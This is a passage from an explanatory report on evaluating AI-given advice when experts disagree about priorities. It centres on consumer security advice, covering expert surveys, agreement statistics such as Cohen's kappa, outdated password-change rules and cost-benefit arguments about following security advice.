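# Judging AI advice when experts disagree about what matters most

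## The problem: plenty of sound advice and no agreed order

People ask AI systems such as ChatGPT for advice about their health, money, jobs and account security. In several of these fields, specialists accept most of the advice but disagree about which parts should come first. This makes an AI system's answer hard to judge, because there is no single expert list to compare it with. Researchers have studied this most closely in security advice for ordinary users, and there is further evidence from medicine and mental health.

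Suppose someone with a phone, a laptop and a few dozen online accounts types "what should I do to stay safe online?" A defensible answer could recommend dozens of actions, such as installing updates, getting a password manager (a program that creates and stores a different password for each account), turning on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from an app), backing up photos, leaving unexpected attachments alone and installing an ad blocker. This report calls each recommended action a piece of advice; some studies call it an imperative. Few specialists would call any of these useless. But hardly anyone will do dozens of new things, so the answer has to put something first, and security experts give different answers when researchers ask them what that should be. This report uses "priority disagreement" to mean that experts accept the same pieces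 of advice as useful but rank their importance differently.

### Four things to disagree about

If two experts write different lists for this person, they may disagree about whether an action works, how much it matters compared with the others, whether the person can carry it out, or which harms the person most wants to avoid.

Experts disagree about whether some actions work, such as avoiding public Wi-Fi. The US Federal Trade Commission tells consumers that connecting in a café or airport is "usually safe", because most websites now encrypt the data they exchange with the user's device. In June 2025, however, another US agency, the Transportation Security Administration, warned air passengers against using free airport Wi-Fi. *Google urges users to avoid public Wi-Fi* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Google told phone users that November to avoid public Wi-Fi whenever possible. The Swiss cyber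 security agency advised people in 2022 not to use e-banking or read email at public hotspots, as a rule. CyberScoop's *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity professionals have signed a letter against outdated advice of this kind.

This disagreement is about a question of fact. Google's stated reason is that the networks "can be unencrypted". That may well be true, but an unencrypted network doesn't expose the contents of a bank's website that encrypts its own traffic, so the FTC seems to have the stronger argument about the mechanism. A count of people who actually lose money or accounts this way would mostly settle the question.

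People who agree that staying off public Wi-Fi prevents a few thefts can still disagree about whether to mention it. Consumer Reports, the US product-testing magazine, quotes two security professionals who do. Wisniewski thinks ordinary people have limited patience for security and would do better to spend it on passwords and two-factor authentication. Davis replies that dropping a good habit is a bad idea even if the odds of an attack are extremely remote. Ad blockers raise a milder version of the same issue. The campaign behind the letter considered adding them to its core guidance but decided against it for now. In The Hacklore Newsletter, it grants that blockers reduce exposure to malicious ads but finds that they do little about the most common risks, such as account takeover through phishing (messages that trick people into handing over a password).

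How much an action matters is partly a question of fact and partly one of value. The number of break-ins it prevents is a fact, though a hard one to get. Whether one emptied savings account is worse than fifty hijacked social media profiles is a value judgment, and disagreements about priorities are mostly about judgments of this kind.

Whether the person can carry out the action depends on their circumstances. A hardware security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps at login, protects strongly against phishing, but it costs money and is easy to lose. An expert who recommends one may be picturing somebody who buys two and keeps the spare in a drawer, while an expert who prefers a phone app may be picturing somebody who loses their only key on holiday and can't get back into any account. Both can be right about the person they have in mind. There is a true answer for the person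 asking, who knows it better than either expert does.

Copying photos to an online storage service guards against losing them but creates a second place from which they could leak. Someone who dreads losing the only pictures of a dead parent will want the copy, while someone who would be ruined if their private pictures leaked may not. More data about storage services would help each of them a little, but their choices differ because they value different things.

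Security specialists handle part of this with a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack a person, how, and what the person would lose. Most general advice assumes a distant stranger who wants access to accounts. Another issue of The Hacklore Newsletter, for example, attributes most account takeovers to phishing, impersonation, reused passwords and missing multi-factor authentication, and recommends updates, multi-factor authentication and a password manager. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set built from posts on the forum site Reddit, which includes the question of whether an abuser could track someone through the accessories connected to their devices. That attacker may live in the same house and know the phone's passcode. Writing passwords in a notebook at home protects reasonably well against the stranger but poorly against the abuser.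 The threat model mixes circumstances (who is likely to attack) with values (which loss would hurt most), and two experts who make different unstated assumptions about the attacker will rank the same advice differently even if they agree on every fact.

Two experts' lists of advice can differ for several reasons that the lists don't show. If one expert leaves out the warning about public Wi-Fi, for example, a reader can't tell whether that expert thinks the warning is wrong, thinks it is trivial, or assumed the person never uses public Wi-Fi.

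### Where the right answer comes from

Anyone scoring an adviser has to decide which answer counts as correct, which researchers call the ground truth. They can look it up for a quiz on capital cities. For a question like "What should I do first?", they have to ask experts, and the quality of the ground truth then depends on how the experts handled their disagreements.

For open questions, researchers often write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, instead of one model answer. Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote one for each of their 450 questions. One question is why a Tor "bridge" hides a person's use of Tor when governments can ask for bridges too. Tor is a network that conceals which sites a person visits, and a bridge is an unlisted way into it. An answer earns 5 points for conveying that a full list of bridges is hard to compile, 5 for explaining that extra software disguises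 the traffic, and 3 for confirming that governments can find and block bridges. It earns 3 more for not claiming that governments can easily block all of them, and 5 for not claiming that bridges fail to hide Tor use. These criteria total 21 points, leaving aside separate ones for tone and relevance. An answer that meets every criterion except the one on disguised traffic scores 16 of 21, or 76%.

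The points in a rubric matter as much as the criteria. Meiklejohn and colleagues assigned points by relative importance, so every rubric contains somebody's ranking. This is fairly harmless for the Tor question, since nearly all of the content is factual. But a rubric for "what should I do to stay safe online?" might give 5 points to a password manager and 2 to backups, and experts disagree about exactly that kind of ranking.

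When two experts differ over a criterion or a label, researchers usually adjudicate by settling the difference through discussion or bringing in another rater, so that one label remains. In HelpBench, a second expert worked through each rubric with the first, and the pairs resolved every disagreement over how to score a sample answer. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026), two researchers separately labelled 1,325 messages to chatbots as related to security and privacy or not. They agreed on 83%, discussed the rest, and used the result as ground truth.

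That is a sensible way to deal with slips and misreadings, and it can work for questions of fact if the discussion turns up new evidence. Its benefit is much less clear when the two people want to avoid different harms. One of them gives way, and the final label does not record their disagreement.

### Putting a number on agreement

An agreement statistic measures how much raters agree, often after correcting for agreement by chance. Suppose two experts mark each of the same 100 pieces of security advice as a top priority or not. The counts below are invented.

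| | Expert B: top priority | Expert B: not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A: top priority | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Expert A: not | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items that both experts marked the same way, here (10 + 70) / 100 = 0.80. This overstates their agreement on priorities, because 70 of those 80 items are ones that neither expert picked. Each expert chose 20 pieces of advice, and only 10 were the same.

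Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Expert A marks 20% of items as top priority and so does Expert B, so if both handed out their marks at random they would both say "top priority" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the items and both say "not" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Expected chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

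A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A kappa of 0.375 counts as "fair" by a common rule of thumb, though the cut-offs are conventions.

Kappa can be low even when experts accept almost all the same advice. Suppose the same two experts mark each of the 100 pieces of advice as useful or not. If each calls 95 useful, with 91 that both accept and 1 that both reject, their raw agreement is 0.92. But two people who say yes to nearly everything will usually agree by chance, so chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is only about 0.16. A low kappa on usefulness is therefore weak evidence of disagreement, and it is worth reading alongside the raw counts. The 83% that Kim and colleagues report is raw agreement, so how impressive it is depends on how often each researcher said yes.

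Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, works with missing ratings, and can give small disagreements, such as second place against third, less weight than large ones. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in numerical scores comes from real differences between the things scored and how much comes from the raters.

These numbers don't explain why the raters differ. The 0.375 above would be the same whether Expert B had outdated beliefs about encryption or had pictured a user with an abusive partner.

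### Why it matters for AI advisers

A chatbot's answer presents its advice in some order, whether or not anybody intended one. A person with limited effort to put into security (researchers call this a compliance budget) may well stop after the first two or three items.

The person is also less likely to see that order challenged. Someone who asks on a forum gets several replies and can watch people argue about them. Kim and colleagues point out that a chat with a language model is private and one-to-one, with no community to review the answer. But *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic's study of conversations with its chatbot, found that 22% of people mentioned seeking other support, including from family, friends, professionals and websites. The real share is probably higher, because some people may not have mentioned it.

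Many people already turn to AI for advice. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users, and practical guidance is among its leading uses, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February and found that about half use chatbots, roughly a quarter of all adults use them daily, and one in ten use them for emotional support. Health is the best-measured kind of advice. KFF, a health policy organisation, found in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Yam (2026) reports from a June survey that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. In Britain,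 67% of respondents to an Oxford Internet Institute survey said they trust language models for health information.

How much AI use counts as advice depends on the definition, but even a small fraction of a billion people is a lot of people. A summary by the United Nations University (UNU) put practical guidance at around 29% of ChatGPT use in 2025, but that category includes tutoring and workout plans. Anthropic counted only conversations in which people ask what they should do in their personal lives, and got about 6% of a sample of roughly 639,000. Just over half of those concerned health or careers. Kim and colleagues found only 14,727 security and privacy messages among 1.7 million, a little under 1%, and not all of those asked for advice.

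People also tend to follow the advice AI gives them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had chatted about hobbies. Even when the researchers rated the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it. These results are self-reported, and none of the conversations was about security.

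A human expert with eccentric priorities passes them on to some friends and relatives, who may hear something different from the next expert they meet. A widely used model can give millions of people the same first piece of advice. This isn't bad in itself, and organisers of public awareness campaigns would welcome that reach for one consistent message. It becomes a problem when the right order depends on the person, because a user worried about a scammer and a user worried about a spouse may get the same list. The lists may not be that uniform, though, since Kim and colleagues asked commercial models each question ten times and sometimes got contradictory answers.

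## How far security experts agree

Security experts broadly agree that a few pieces of advice belong near the top, such as installing updates, using a different password for every account and turning on two-factor authentication. They agree much less about what comes next, but how much less is hard to say because researchers have measured agreement in two very different ways. Some asked each expert to name a few pieces of advice from memory, which can make experts look more divided than they are. Others asked experts to grade every item on a long list, which makes nearly everything look important.

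### Three pieces of advice from each expert

In early 2014, three researchers at Google asked security experts for the top three pieces of advice they would give to someone who isn't tech-savvy (Ion, Reeder and Consolvo, 2015, *no one can hack my mind*). They recruited mainly through Google's security blog, accepted anyone with at least five years of working in or studying computer security, and got 231 usable responses. Just under half of the experts lived in the US and 69% worked in industry.

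The same three researchers sorted the answers into 152 different pieces of advice. "Keep systems and software up to date" was the most common, with 90 mentions, but 61% of the experts didn't mention it. Unique passwords got 68 mentions, strong passwords 58, two-factor authentication 36, antivirus software 35 and password managers 33. Of the 152 pieces, 107 each came from three experts or fewer, including advice to install a particular Microsoft security toolkit and advice not to look for porn.

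The figure of 152 depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the answers. They counted "be suspicious in general" separately from being suspicious of links in email, although an expert who named one would hardly object to the other. The answers overlap more in broader categories, with 128 experts (55%) mentioning account security and 97 (42%) mentioning updates. The researchers found agreement within some of these categories. Everyone who mentioned updates wanted people to install them. Advice on accounts varied more, because some experts recommended password managers, some recommended passphrases and a few recommended writing passwords down, which are competing solutions to the same problem.

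The researchers also warn against reading the mention counts as a ranking, because they never asked anyone to compare pieces of advice. An expert who named updates, unique passwords and two-factor authentication might rank backups fourth or much lower.

Asking each expert for only three pieces of advice can hide agreement. Suppose all 231 experts agree that the same ten pieces of advice matter most and that all ten matter equally, and each expert names three of them at random. About 69 experts, or 30%, would then name each piece. The chance that two experts' lists have nothing in common would be (7 × 6 × 5) / (10 × 9 × 8), or 29%, even though the experts agree about what matters most.

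Eleven pieces of advice drew half of the survey's 837 mentions, which looks like a shared core. But the remaining half was spread over 141 others, and experts who all had the same short list in mind wouldn't name so many. So the survey is decent evidence that experts share a core and add their own favourites to it, but poor evidence of how they would rank the advice in that core.

### The same questions in 2018 and 2024

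Ion and colleagues also asked the experts which three things they do to protect themselves, and had them grade 20 pieces of advice. They put similar questions to 294 non-experts in the US, recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Two later teams repeated the study. Busse, Schäfer and Smith (2019), in *Replication*, surveyed 75 experts and 288 non-experts in 2018. Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Replication*, surveyed 75 experts and 990 non-experts in 2024, and briefly interviewed 35 experts at three events in Europe.

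Busse and colleagues found that the most common expert advice had barely changed in four years, with one notable exception, while the advice that few experts gave had changed a fair amount. This is roughly what we would expect if experts agree on a core of advice and each add their own favourites, since a new group of experts brings new favourites.

Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experts who named a password manager among the three main things they do for their own security rose from 12% to 59%. Experts and non-experts both named two-factor authentication more often, with the sharper rise among non-experts. The share of non-experts who named antivirus software fell from 42% to 17%. Experts also named updates and unique passwords less often than before.

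These figures describe what people do, which may differ from what they would recommend. Fewer mentions also don't necessarily mean that a practice has become less important. Ortloff and colleagues suggest that experts may now take updates for granted because devices install them automatically. The same may be true of unique passwords, since people who let a password manager generate their passwords get unique ones automatically.

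The experts surveyed in 2024 were also different people from those surveyed in 2014. The share in the US fell from 47% to 5%, and the share working at universities rose from 15% to 43%. The minimum experience dropped from five years to one, and the researchers found 48 of the 75 experts in 2024 through personal contacts. The change of sample probably doesn't explain a rise from 12% to 59%, but it could easily explain a shift of ten points.

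The grades measure agreement better than the mentions do, because Ortloff and colleagues asked all their experts to grade the same 27 pieces of advice. For seven of those pieces, the table shows the percentage of the 75 experts who chose each grade, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Some rows add up to less than 100% because of rounding or "don't know" answers.

| Piece of advice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
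| Turn on automatic updates | 0 | 3 | 8 | 28 | 61 |
| Use a password manager | 1 | 1 | 13 | 28 | 56 |
| Use two-factor authentication | 3 | 8 | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| Use antivirus software | 17 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 23 |
| Don't write passwords on paper | 12 | 20 | 24 | 13 | 28 |
| Use a hardware security key | 11 | 25 | 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Ask an AI for security advice | 20 | 29 | 23 | 20 | 5 |

Experts agree strongly on the advice in the first three rows. For automatic updates, 89% chose one of the top two grades and nobody chose the lowest. For antivirus software, their grades were spread almost evenly across the scale, with 17% giving the advice the lowest grade and 23% the highest. The average grade of about 3.2 could be mistaken for general mild approval.

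Some of that split may come from the wording. Several interviewees said that Windows now has good built-in protection, so most people don't need a separate product. An expert who read "use antivirus software" as "leave the built-in protection on" could give it a 5, and one who read it as "buy a product" could give it a 1, even if they agreed on what people should do.

A bigger problem with the grading question is that it asked for a single grade covering both how effective the advice is and how realistic it is for ordinary people to follow. Busse and colleagues tested this in 2018 by asking both the combined question and separate ones. The answers on effectiveness and realism differed for password security, two-factor authentication, links and attachments, and application updates. Ortloff and colleagues knew this but went back to the combined question to keep their survey short. A grade of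 2 for hardware keys could therefore come from an expert who thinks they add little, or from one who thinks they work very well but nobody will carry one.

Experts also don't do everything they recommend. In the 2024 survey, 80% called it good advice not to open email attachments from unknown senders, but only 11% said they never open them. The experts were rating advice for people who aren't tech-savvy, and they may trust themselves to spot a dangerous file. Ranking practices by what experts do would put different ones first than ranking them by what experts advise, so anyone building a ground truth has to choose between the two.

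### What both groups thought of asking an AI

Ortloff and colleagues were the first of the three teams to ask about getting security advice from a language model such as ChatGPT. Among experts, 25% gave the idea one of the top two grades and 49% gave it one of the bottom two. Non-experts, who answered separate questions on effectiveness and realism, were similarly unenthusiastic. About 27% thought asking an AI would be effective, and 31% said they would be likely to do it.

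These grades are from 2024, and models have improved a lot since then, so the grades are a poor guide to what either group would say today. The experts also may not have been grading the quality of the answers. In the interviews, they talked about AI mostly as a privacy risk and worried that companies would train models on what users typed. An expert with that worry could have given AI advice a 1 even if they thought the advice was fine.

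### Grading 374 pieces of advice

The largest study, by Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020), *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, examined the advice that people find online. The team had 50 crowdworkers write search queries about security and collected the top 20 Google results for each query. They added pages from websites that ten security researchers, IT staff and librarians recommended. Two team members then extracted 374 different pieces of advice for ordinary users from these documents by hand.

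In May and June 2019, 41 security professionals judged this list. To qualify, they needed a security certification or at least two kinds of practical experience, such as testing a system by trying to break into it. Only three were academics. They judged random batches of ten pieces for a dollar per piece, and three of them judged each piece.

The first judgment was whether following the advice would improve a typical user's security, harm it or do nothing. *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education* (Redmiles, 2019), a doctoral dissertation that reports the same study, gives the full breakdown. All three experts thought 248 pieces of advice would help, and two of the three thought another 85 would. These make up the 89% that the study reports as effective. A majority called 26 pieces useless and 7 harmful. The three experts gave three different answers on the remaining 8.

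Reliability was high on whether the advice works, with an intraclass correlation of 0.876. If that figure is for the average of three experts' answers, as it often is, a single expert's reliability would be about 0.70, which is still respectable. The figure doesn't measure agreement on which piece of advice should come first.

Three experts is also a small sample. The eight pieces of advice that split the experts three ways included not opening attachments from unknown senders, which 80% of Ortloff and colleagues' experts called good advice. Another was "You should not use a password manager". One of the three experts judged that this would improve people's security, although all three who judged the opposite advice said that using a password manager would help. That expert may have sincerely held a minority view, or someone may have missed the word "not".

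### What "118 in the top 5" means

In the study's best-known result, experts placed 118 pieces of advice among the top five things they would tell people to do. Redmiles and colleagues call this "a crisis of advice prioritization", but the figure doesn't measure how much the experts disagreed.

Experts answered a question, printed in the dissertation, about how important a piece of advice was "to recommend to the typical end user" for a personal computer or mobile device. They could call it "The number 1 behavior I would recommend," place it in their top 3, top 5 or top 10, recommend it outside the top 10, or not recommend it at all. Each piece of advice received the median, or middle, of its experts' answers.

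| Median answer | Pieces of advice |
| --- | --- |
| Number 1 | 3 |
| Top 3 | 22 |
| Top 5 | 118 |
| Top 10 | 187 |
| Recommend, but not in the top 10 | 39 |
| Would not recommend | 5 |

The experts judged each piece of advice separately and did not rank a list, although the answers are worded as places on one. Each expert saw 38 of the 374 pieces on average and could put any number of them in their "top 5".

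Some of the 41 experts rated more than five pieces of advice "top 5" or better. The top three rows of the table add up to 143 pieces with a median of "top 5" or better. Three experts rated each piece, so at least two of them must have chosen "top 5" or better for each of the 143, which makes at least 286 such ratings. If every expert had kept to five pieces, there could have been no more than 205.

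The gap is actually much wider, because each expert saw only part of the list. An expert who sees 38 of 374 pieces of advice at random should find, on average, about 0.5 of their own top five (5 × 38 / 374), so 41 experts should give about 21 "top 5" answers in total. The list contains near-duplicates, so the expected number is somewhat higher, but still far below 286. The experts evidently used "top 5" to mean something like "very important".

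Non-experts rated the same advice even higher when they answered a similar question. They ranked 51 pieces of advice first and another 96 in the top three. This suggests that the question itself leads people to give high ratings, and that experts are less prone to this than most people.

Redmiles and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that experts judged advice in the abstract without seeing all of it. To check whether this mattered, they compared the 26 experts who judged fewer than 30 pieces with the 15 who judged more, and found that the two groups' priority answers did not differ significantly. This is only weak reassurance, because experts in both groups judged one piece at a time and did not have to leave anything out.

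The 118 figure shows that experts rate many pieces of advice very important when asked about them one at a time. That supports the study's claim that there is too much advice and too little pruning. But the figure would be the same if all 41 experts ranked the whole list in the same order, as long as they graded just as generously.

The researchers also tried to work out a full ranking. They used matrix factorization, which uses patterns in the answers experts gave to estimate the ones they didn't. Film recommendation systems use the same method to predict what someone would think of films they haven't rated. The University of Maryland's *Priority Ranking of Advice by Experts (Computed with Matrix Factorization)* lists the results, with lower scores for higher priorities. Unique passwords come first at 1.81 and updating devices second at 1.88.

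The top of that ranking is believable, but near-duplicates further down show how noisy it is. "Protect devices against power surges" comes 26th with a score of 2.70, just ahead of backing up data, while "Protect your computer from power surges" scores 5.16 and is among the last 20. "Use anti-malware software" scores 1.91 and "Use antivirus" 3.27. Any one expert is unlikely to see such large differences between these versions. Different experts probably judged each one, possibly with different example sentences beside it, and three answers per piece of advice were too few to even out the differences.

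This noise also affects the study's finding that experts and non-experts rank advice very differently. The correlation between their two computed rankings (Kendall's tau) is 0.175. Ignoring ties, the rankings put about 59% of pairs of advice in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Experts and non-experts probably do differ, as the Google survey and its replications also found. But noise would make the rankings match poorly even if the two groups agreed, so the groups probably differ less than their rankings do.

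Security experts favor a few pieces of advice however researchers ask the question. Experts in the 2019 study gave their highest grade to three pieces of advice. Two of these, updating and using unique passwords, were also among the three leading pieces in both the 2014 and 2018 surveys. The third leading piece in those surveys, two-factor authentication, got a "top 3" grade in the 2019 study.

Redmiles offers two explanations for why experts struggle to set priorities outside the core. One is that they can rarely show that a piece of advice is useless, because there is so little data on what prevents harm. The other is that they have different goals, so a specialist in account takeovers and a specialist in privacy will stress different things. The second explanation is priority disagreement in the strict sense. These studies can't show how common it is, because none of them had every expert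 rank the same list. A small study could measure it by having a few dozen experts each choose five from the same 30 pieces of advice.

### When the experts are wrong

Experts sometimes disagree because one side is out of date, not because their priorities differ. The clearest example in these studies is the old rule that people should change their passwords regularly.

One of the 374 pieces of advice was to leave passwords unchanged unless they become compromised. All three experts who judged it called it harmful, and their median estimate was that it would raise a typical user's risk by 30%. The computed ranking also places "Change passwords often" (3.67) ahead of the advice against it (5.18).

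This goes against the advice of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency whose guidelines on logins many organisations follow. In 2017, two years before the experts answered, NIST said that organisations should not make people change their passwords on a schedule. Its current guidelines, revised in 2025, are firmer. Organisations must not require regular changes, and must force a change when there is evidence that a password has been compromised. NIST reasons that people who expect to replace a password soon tend to choose a weaker one and then alter it predictably, such as by raising a number at the end.

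The experts have some defence, because NIST wrote these rules for organisations that run login systems. Somebody who voluntarily replaces one long random password with another every few months loses only time. People also don't always find out that a password has been stolen, so they may not know when the exception "unless they become compromised" applies. These are fair reasons to think the advice could be better worded, but they don't come close to justifying a 30% rise in risk for a typical user. The three experts seem to have been repeating a rule that the evidence already weighed against.

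How many experts share the mistake is less clear. Redmiles and colleagues write that many in their study still emphasised changing passwords, but the judgment that this was "harmful" came from three people. In the 2014 survey, only 2% of experts listed changing passwords frequently among the main things they did for their own security, compared with 21% of non-experts. Most experts may have dropped the habit well before NIST changed its guidelines.

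In 2019, all three experts who judged the advice to write passwords on paper called it harmful too. But disagreement is more reasonable here, because whether a notebook is safe depends on which threats the user faces, so experts can differ without any of them being wrong. Five of the 231 experts in 2014 had included writing passwords down in their top three pieces of advice, and one told Ion and colleagues that "Malware can't read a piece of paper." In 2024, 18% of experts gave the advice one of the top two grades and 45% gave it one of the bottom two.

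One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask what would change an expert's mind. For regular password changes, it should be evidence about the passwords people choose when they are forced to change them. For the notebook, it would mostly be information about who else lives in the house.

Agreement statistics can't identify the first kind of case. The three experts who condemned the advice on password changes agreed completely, so there was no disagreement to resolve, and counting their votes would have produced the same mistake. If their answers had been the ground truth for scoring an AI adviser, a model that followed NIST's reasoning would have lost points.

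## What advice costs the person who follows it

Following security advice takes time and attention. When experts disagree about how to rank that advice, an adviser could avoid taking sides by passing on everything that any of them recommends. But someone who loses patience partway down a long list may never reach the items that would have helped most.

### A budget of effort

Researchers first described this limit in workplaces. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the burdens and benefits they expected from complying, both for themselves and for the company. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a certain point, then comply less. They called this limited willingness the compliance budget and urged managers to use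 it where compliance matters most, as they would with money.

*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides from a later talk by Sasse, lists what uses up the budget, including physical and mental effort, delays, having to restart a task after an interruption, and the risk of getting less work done. How large these burdens feel to the person matters more than their measured size, and they add up from one task to the next. One of her examples is having to create four passwords a year for systems that someone opens only once or twice a year.

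The same demand can also be harder on some people than on others. Wendy Grossman's Pelican Crossing column *Human factors* (2009) compares a rested passenger who reaches an empty airport checkpoint with a single parent who arrives after an overnight flight with three overtired children and waits an hour. Both must follow the same rules, but the parent has far less patience left for them.

People who have reached their limit often get around the rules. Sasse mentions gadgets that jiggle a computer mouse so the screen never locks, and staff who copy restricted documents and email them to each other. Over time, some people stop answering work email from home or decline a company laptop.

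Others try to stay secure in their own way. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. Many who broke official policies had worked out less demanding substitutes, which the researchers call shadow security. Of the 118, 108 said they took active steps to protect the information they handled. The share across the company may be lower, because the interviewees had responded to a newsletter and people who care about security were probably more likely to volunteer. Still, people can break a security rule and care about the risk. A home user who writes passwords in a notebook because a password manager seems like too much trouble is doing much the same as these employees.

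A company can add up its demands on staff and drop some of them, but nobody does this for the public. As Pelican Crossing points out, a customer can't ask an online broker to demand less on the grounds that Facebook has 61 privacy settings. Each organisation sees only its own demand, which may look reasonable by itself.

### When ignoring advice makes sense

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argues that people often have good reason to reject security advice. He starts from the premise that people's time is worth something, though advisers usually treat it as free. The US had about 180 million adults online, so at twice the minimum wage, one hour from each of them was worth $2.6 billion.

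He next assumes that everyone who follows the advice bears its cost, but only those it saves from an attack benefit from it. If the advice lowers a person's yearly risk by Δp, and an attack would cost them H, the expected benefit is Δp × H. The advice is worth following only if this exceeds its yearly cost.

Herley then argues that both numbers tend to be small. He puts the share of users who fall for phishing at 0.37% a year. Banks usually refund stolen money, and US rules limit a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers to $50 if the customer reports the loss within two days. Victims mostly lose the time they spend sorting things out.

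The advice may also do nothing about the attack that actually happens. A strong password doesn't help someone whose computer has a keylogger, a program that records everything they type. Changing a password regularly helps only if the thief waits before using the stolen one.

Herley applies this to the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. Suppose this takes one minute a day, or 365 minutes a year, and each victim of phishing spends 10 hours cleaning up. The average user's expected loss is then

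0.0037 × 10 × 60 = 2.22 minutes a year.

Even if inspecting addresses prevented every phishing attack, it would take about 164 times as much time as it saved. These figures are old, but even if ten times as many people fell for phishing, checking would still take about 16 times as much time as it saved.

He also gives a more general example, in which an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes 10 hours of each victim's time. Advice against it should then take each user no more than 0.98 seconds a day to follow. *Should people follow the security advice we give them?*, in Communications of the ACM, calls this "a frighteningly low bar".

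A habit that people have to keep up every day is worthwhile only if it takes very little time, but a one-off action can take longer and still be worthwhile. In Herley's general example, the average user expects to lose six minutes a year. A setting that takes five minutes to turn on and halves the risk would save three minutes a year, so it would make up for those five minutes in under two years. His argument is therefore much stronger against inspecting every link than against turning on automatic updates. Herley thinks much security advice has some benefit. He wants advisers to retire outdated advice, prioritize the rest and aim it at the people most at risk.

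### Objections to Herley's argument

One objection is that the harm may fall on other people. Criminals can use an infected computer to attack others, or a stolen email account to trick its owner's friends. Refunds also move the loss to someone else. Commenting on the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Rational Ignorance*, Nick Owen suggested that people whose losses are insured take less care with their card details, which raises costs for merchants. He added that the merchants then complain to the card companies, which spend heavily on countermeasures. That may work better than asking every cardholder to be more careful.

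Herley's figures for inspecting web addresses largely answer the objection that following advice also protects other people. He estimates that the habit would cost US users $15.9 billion a year in time. He puts total US phishing losses at $60 million, including whatever the banks absorb, and the victims' clean-up time at $96 million, which together come to about 1% of the cost of the advice. The harm to everyone else would have to be around a hundred times the direct harm to make the advice worthwhile. But even a modest benefit to other people could justify advice that takes little effort, such as using automatic updates.

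It is also doubtful that people reject advice because they have judged the risk correctly. Herley thinks they understand it better than experts do, because they respond to what usually happens while experts talk about the worst case. But most people rarely see up close an attack that hits 0.37% of people a year, so they have little to base an estimate on. The average loss isn't all that matters, either. People insure their houses even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back, because they couldn't afford to lose the house. Similarly, someone could reasonably spend more than the expected loss on protecting their life savings, especially as the US refund rules, which cover unauthorised transfers, may not help someone tricked into sending the money.

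In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested how well people decide whether to use two-factor authentication when they know the odds. They recruited 150 workers on Mechanical Turk to look after a mock bank account containing up to $5 of real money. Each worker saw the chance that a simulated hacker would empty the account (1%, 20% or 50%) and how far two-factor authentication would reduce it (by 50% or 90%). Workers who turned it on had to enter a code from a text message at every login. The researchers valued the time this took at $4.97 an hour and calculated whether each worker's choice had been worth it.

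In the first round, 48% made the better choice, and in a second round 58% did. Guessing would get a yes-or-no choice right half the time, so this is weak evidence that people weigh security risks well. Workers did best when the risk was high. In the first round, 63% of those in the riskiest games made the better choice, compared with 33% in the safest games, where two-factor authentication was never worth the time. The other two-thirds in the safest games were too cautious, whereas security professionals usually complain that people are careless. People may be more cautious when researchers are watching and the extra effort lasts only five days.

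Herley (2013) replies in a later essay, *More is Not the Answer*, that it hardly matters whether users are mistaken. Nobody can force them to follow most advice, so advisers have to convince them that it is worth the effort. This point about persuasion is fair, but it doesn't show that ignoring the advice is the right choice. The point also matters less for people who ask a chatbot how to stay safe, since they have already decided to make some effort and want to know where to put it.

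The third objection is that some people face much higher risks than average. A figure of 0.37% a year is of little use to an activist whose government wants to read their messages, or to someone whose former partner knows their passwords. Herley largely accepts this, noting that the same browser may protect a portfolio worth millions or an account its owner barely uses, and that advice suited to the first is wasteful for the second.

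Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson calculated when two-factor authentication is worth using for Mechanical Turk workers, and the answer varied greatly between workers. They assumed that it prevents half of all account thefts. For a worker who logs in daily and keeps $741 in the account, it is worth using if the yearly risk of theft is above 4.9%. For one who logs in just as often but keeps very little there, the risk would have to be 68%. If everyone used it, the workers would lose a net $126 a week per 1,000 people, but if only those who benefit used it, they would gain $96.

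The dollar totals are only an illustration, because the researchers picked the risks arbitrarily (20% a year for a quarter of workers and 1% for the rest). The totals also count the one-off set-up time every week, which makes two-factor authentication look more expensive than it is. The calculation still shows that the same advice can be worthwhile for one person and a waste of time for another, even when it works equally well for both.

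### How well the budget idea has held up

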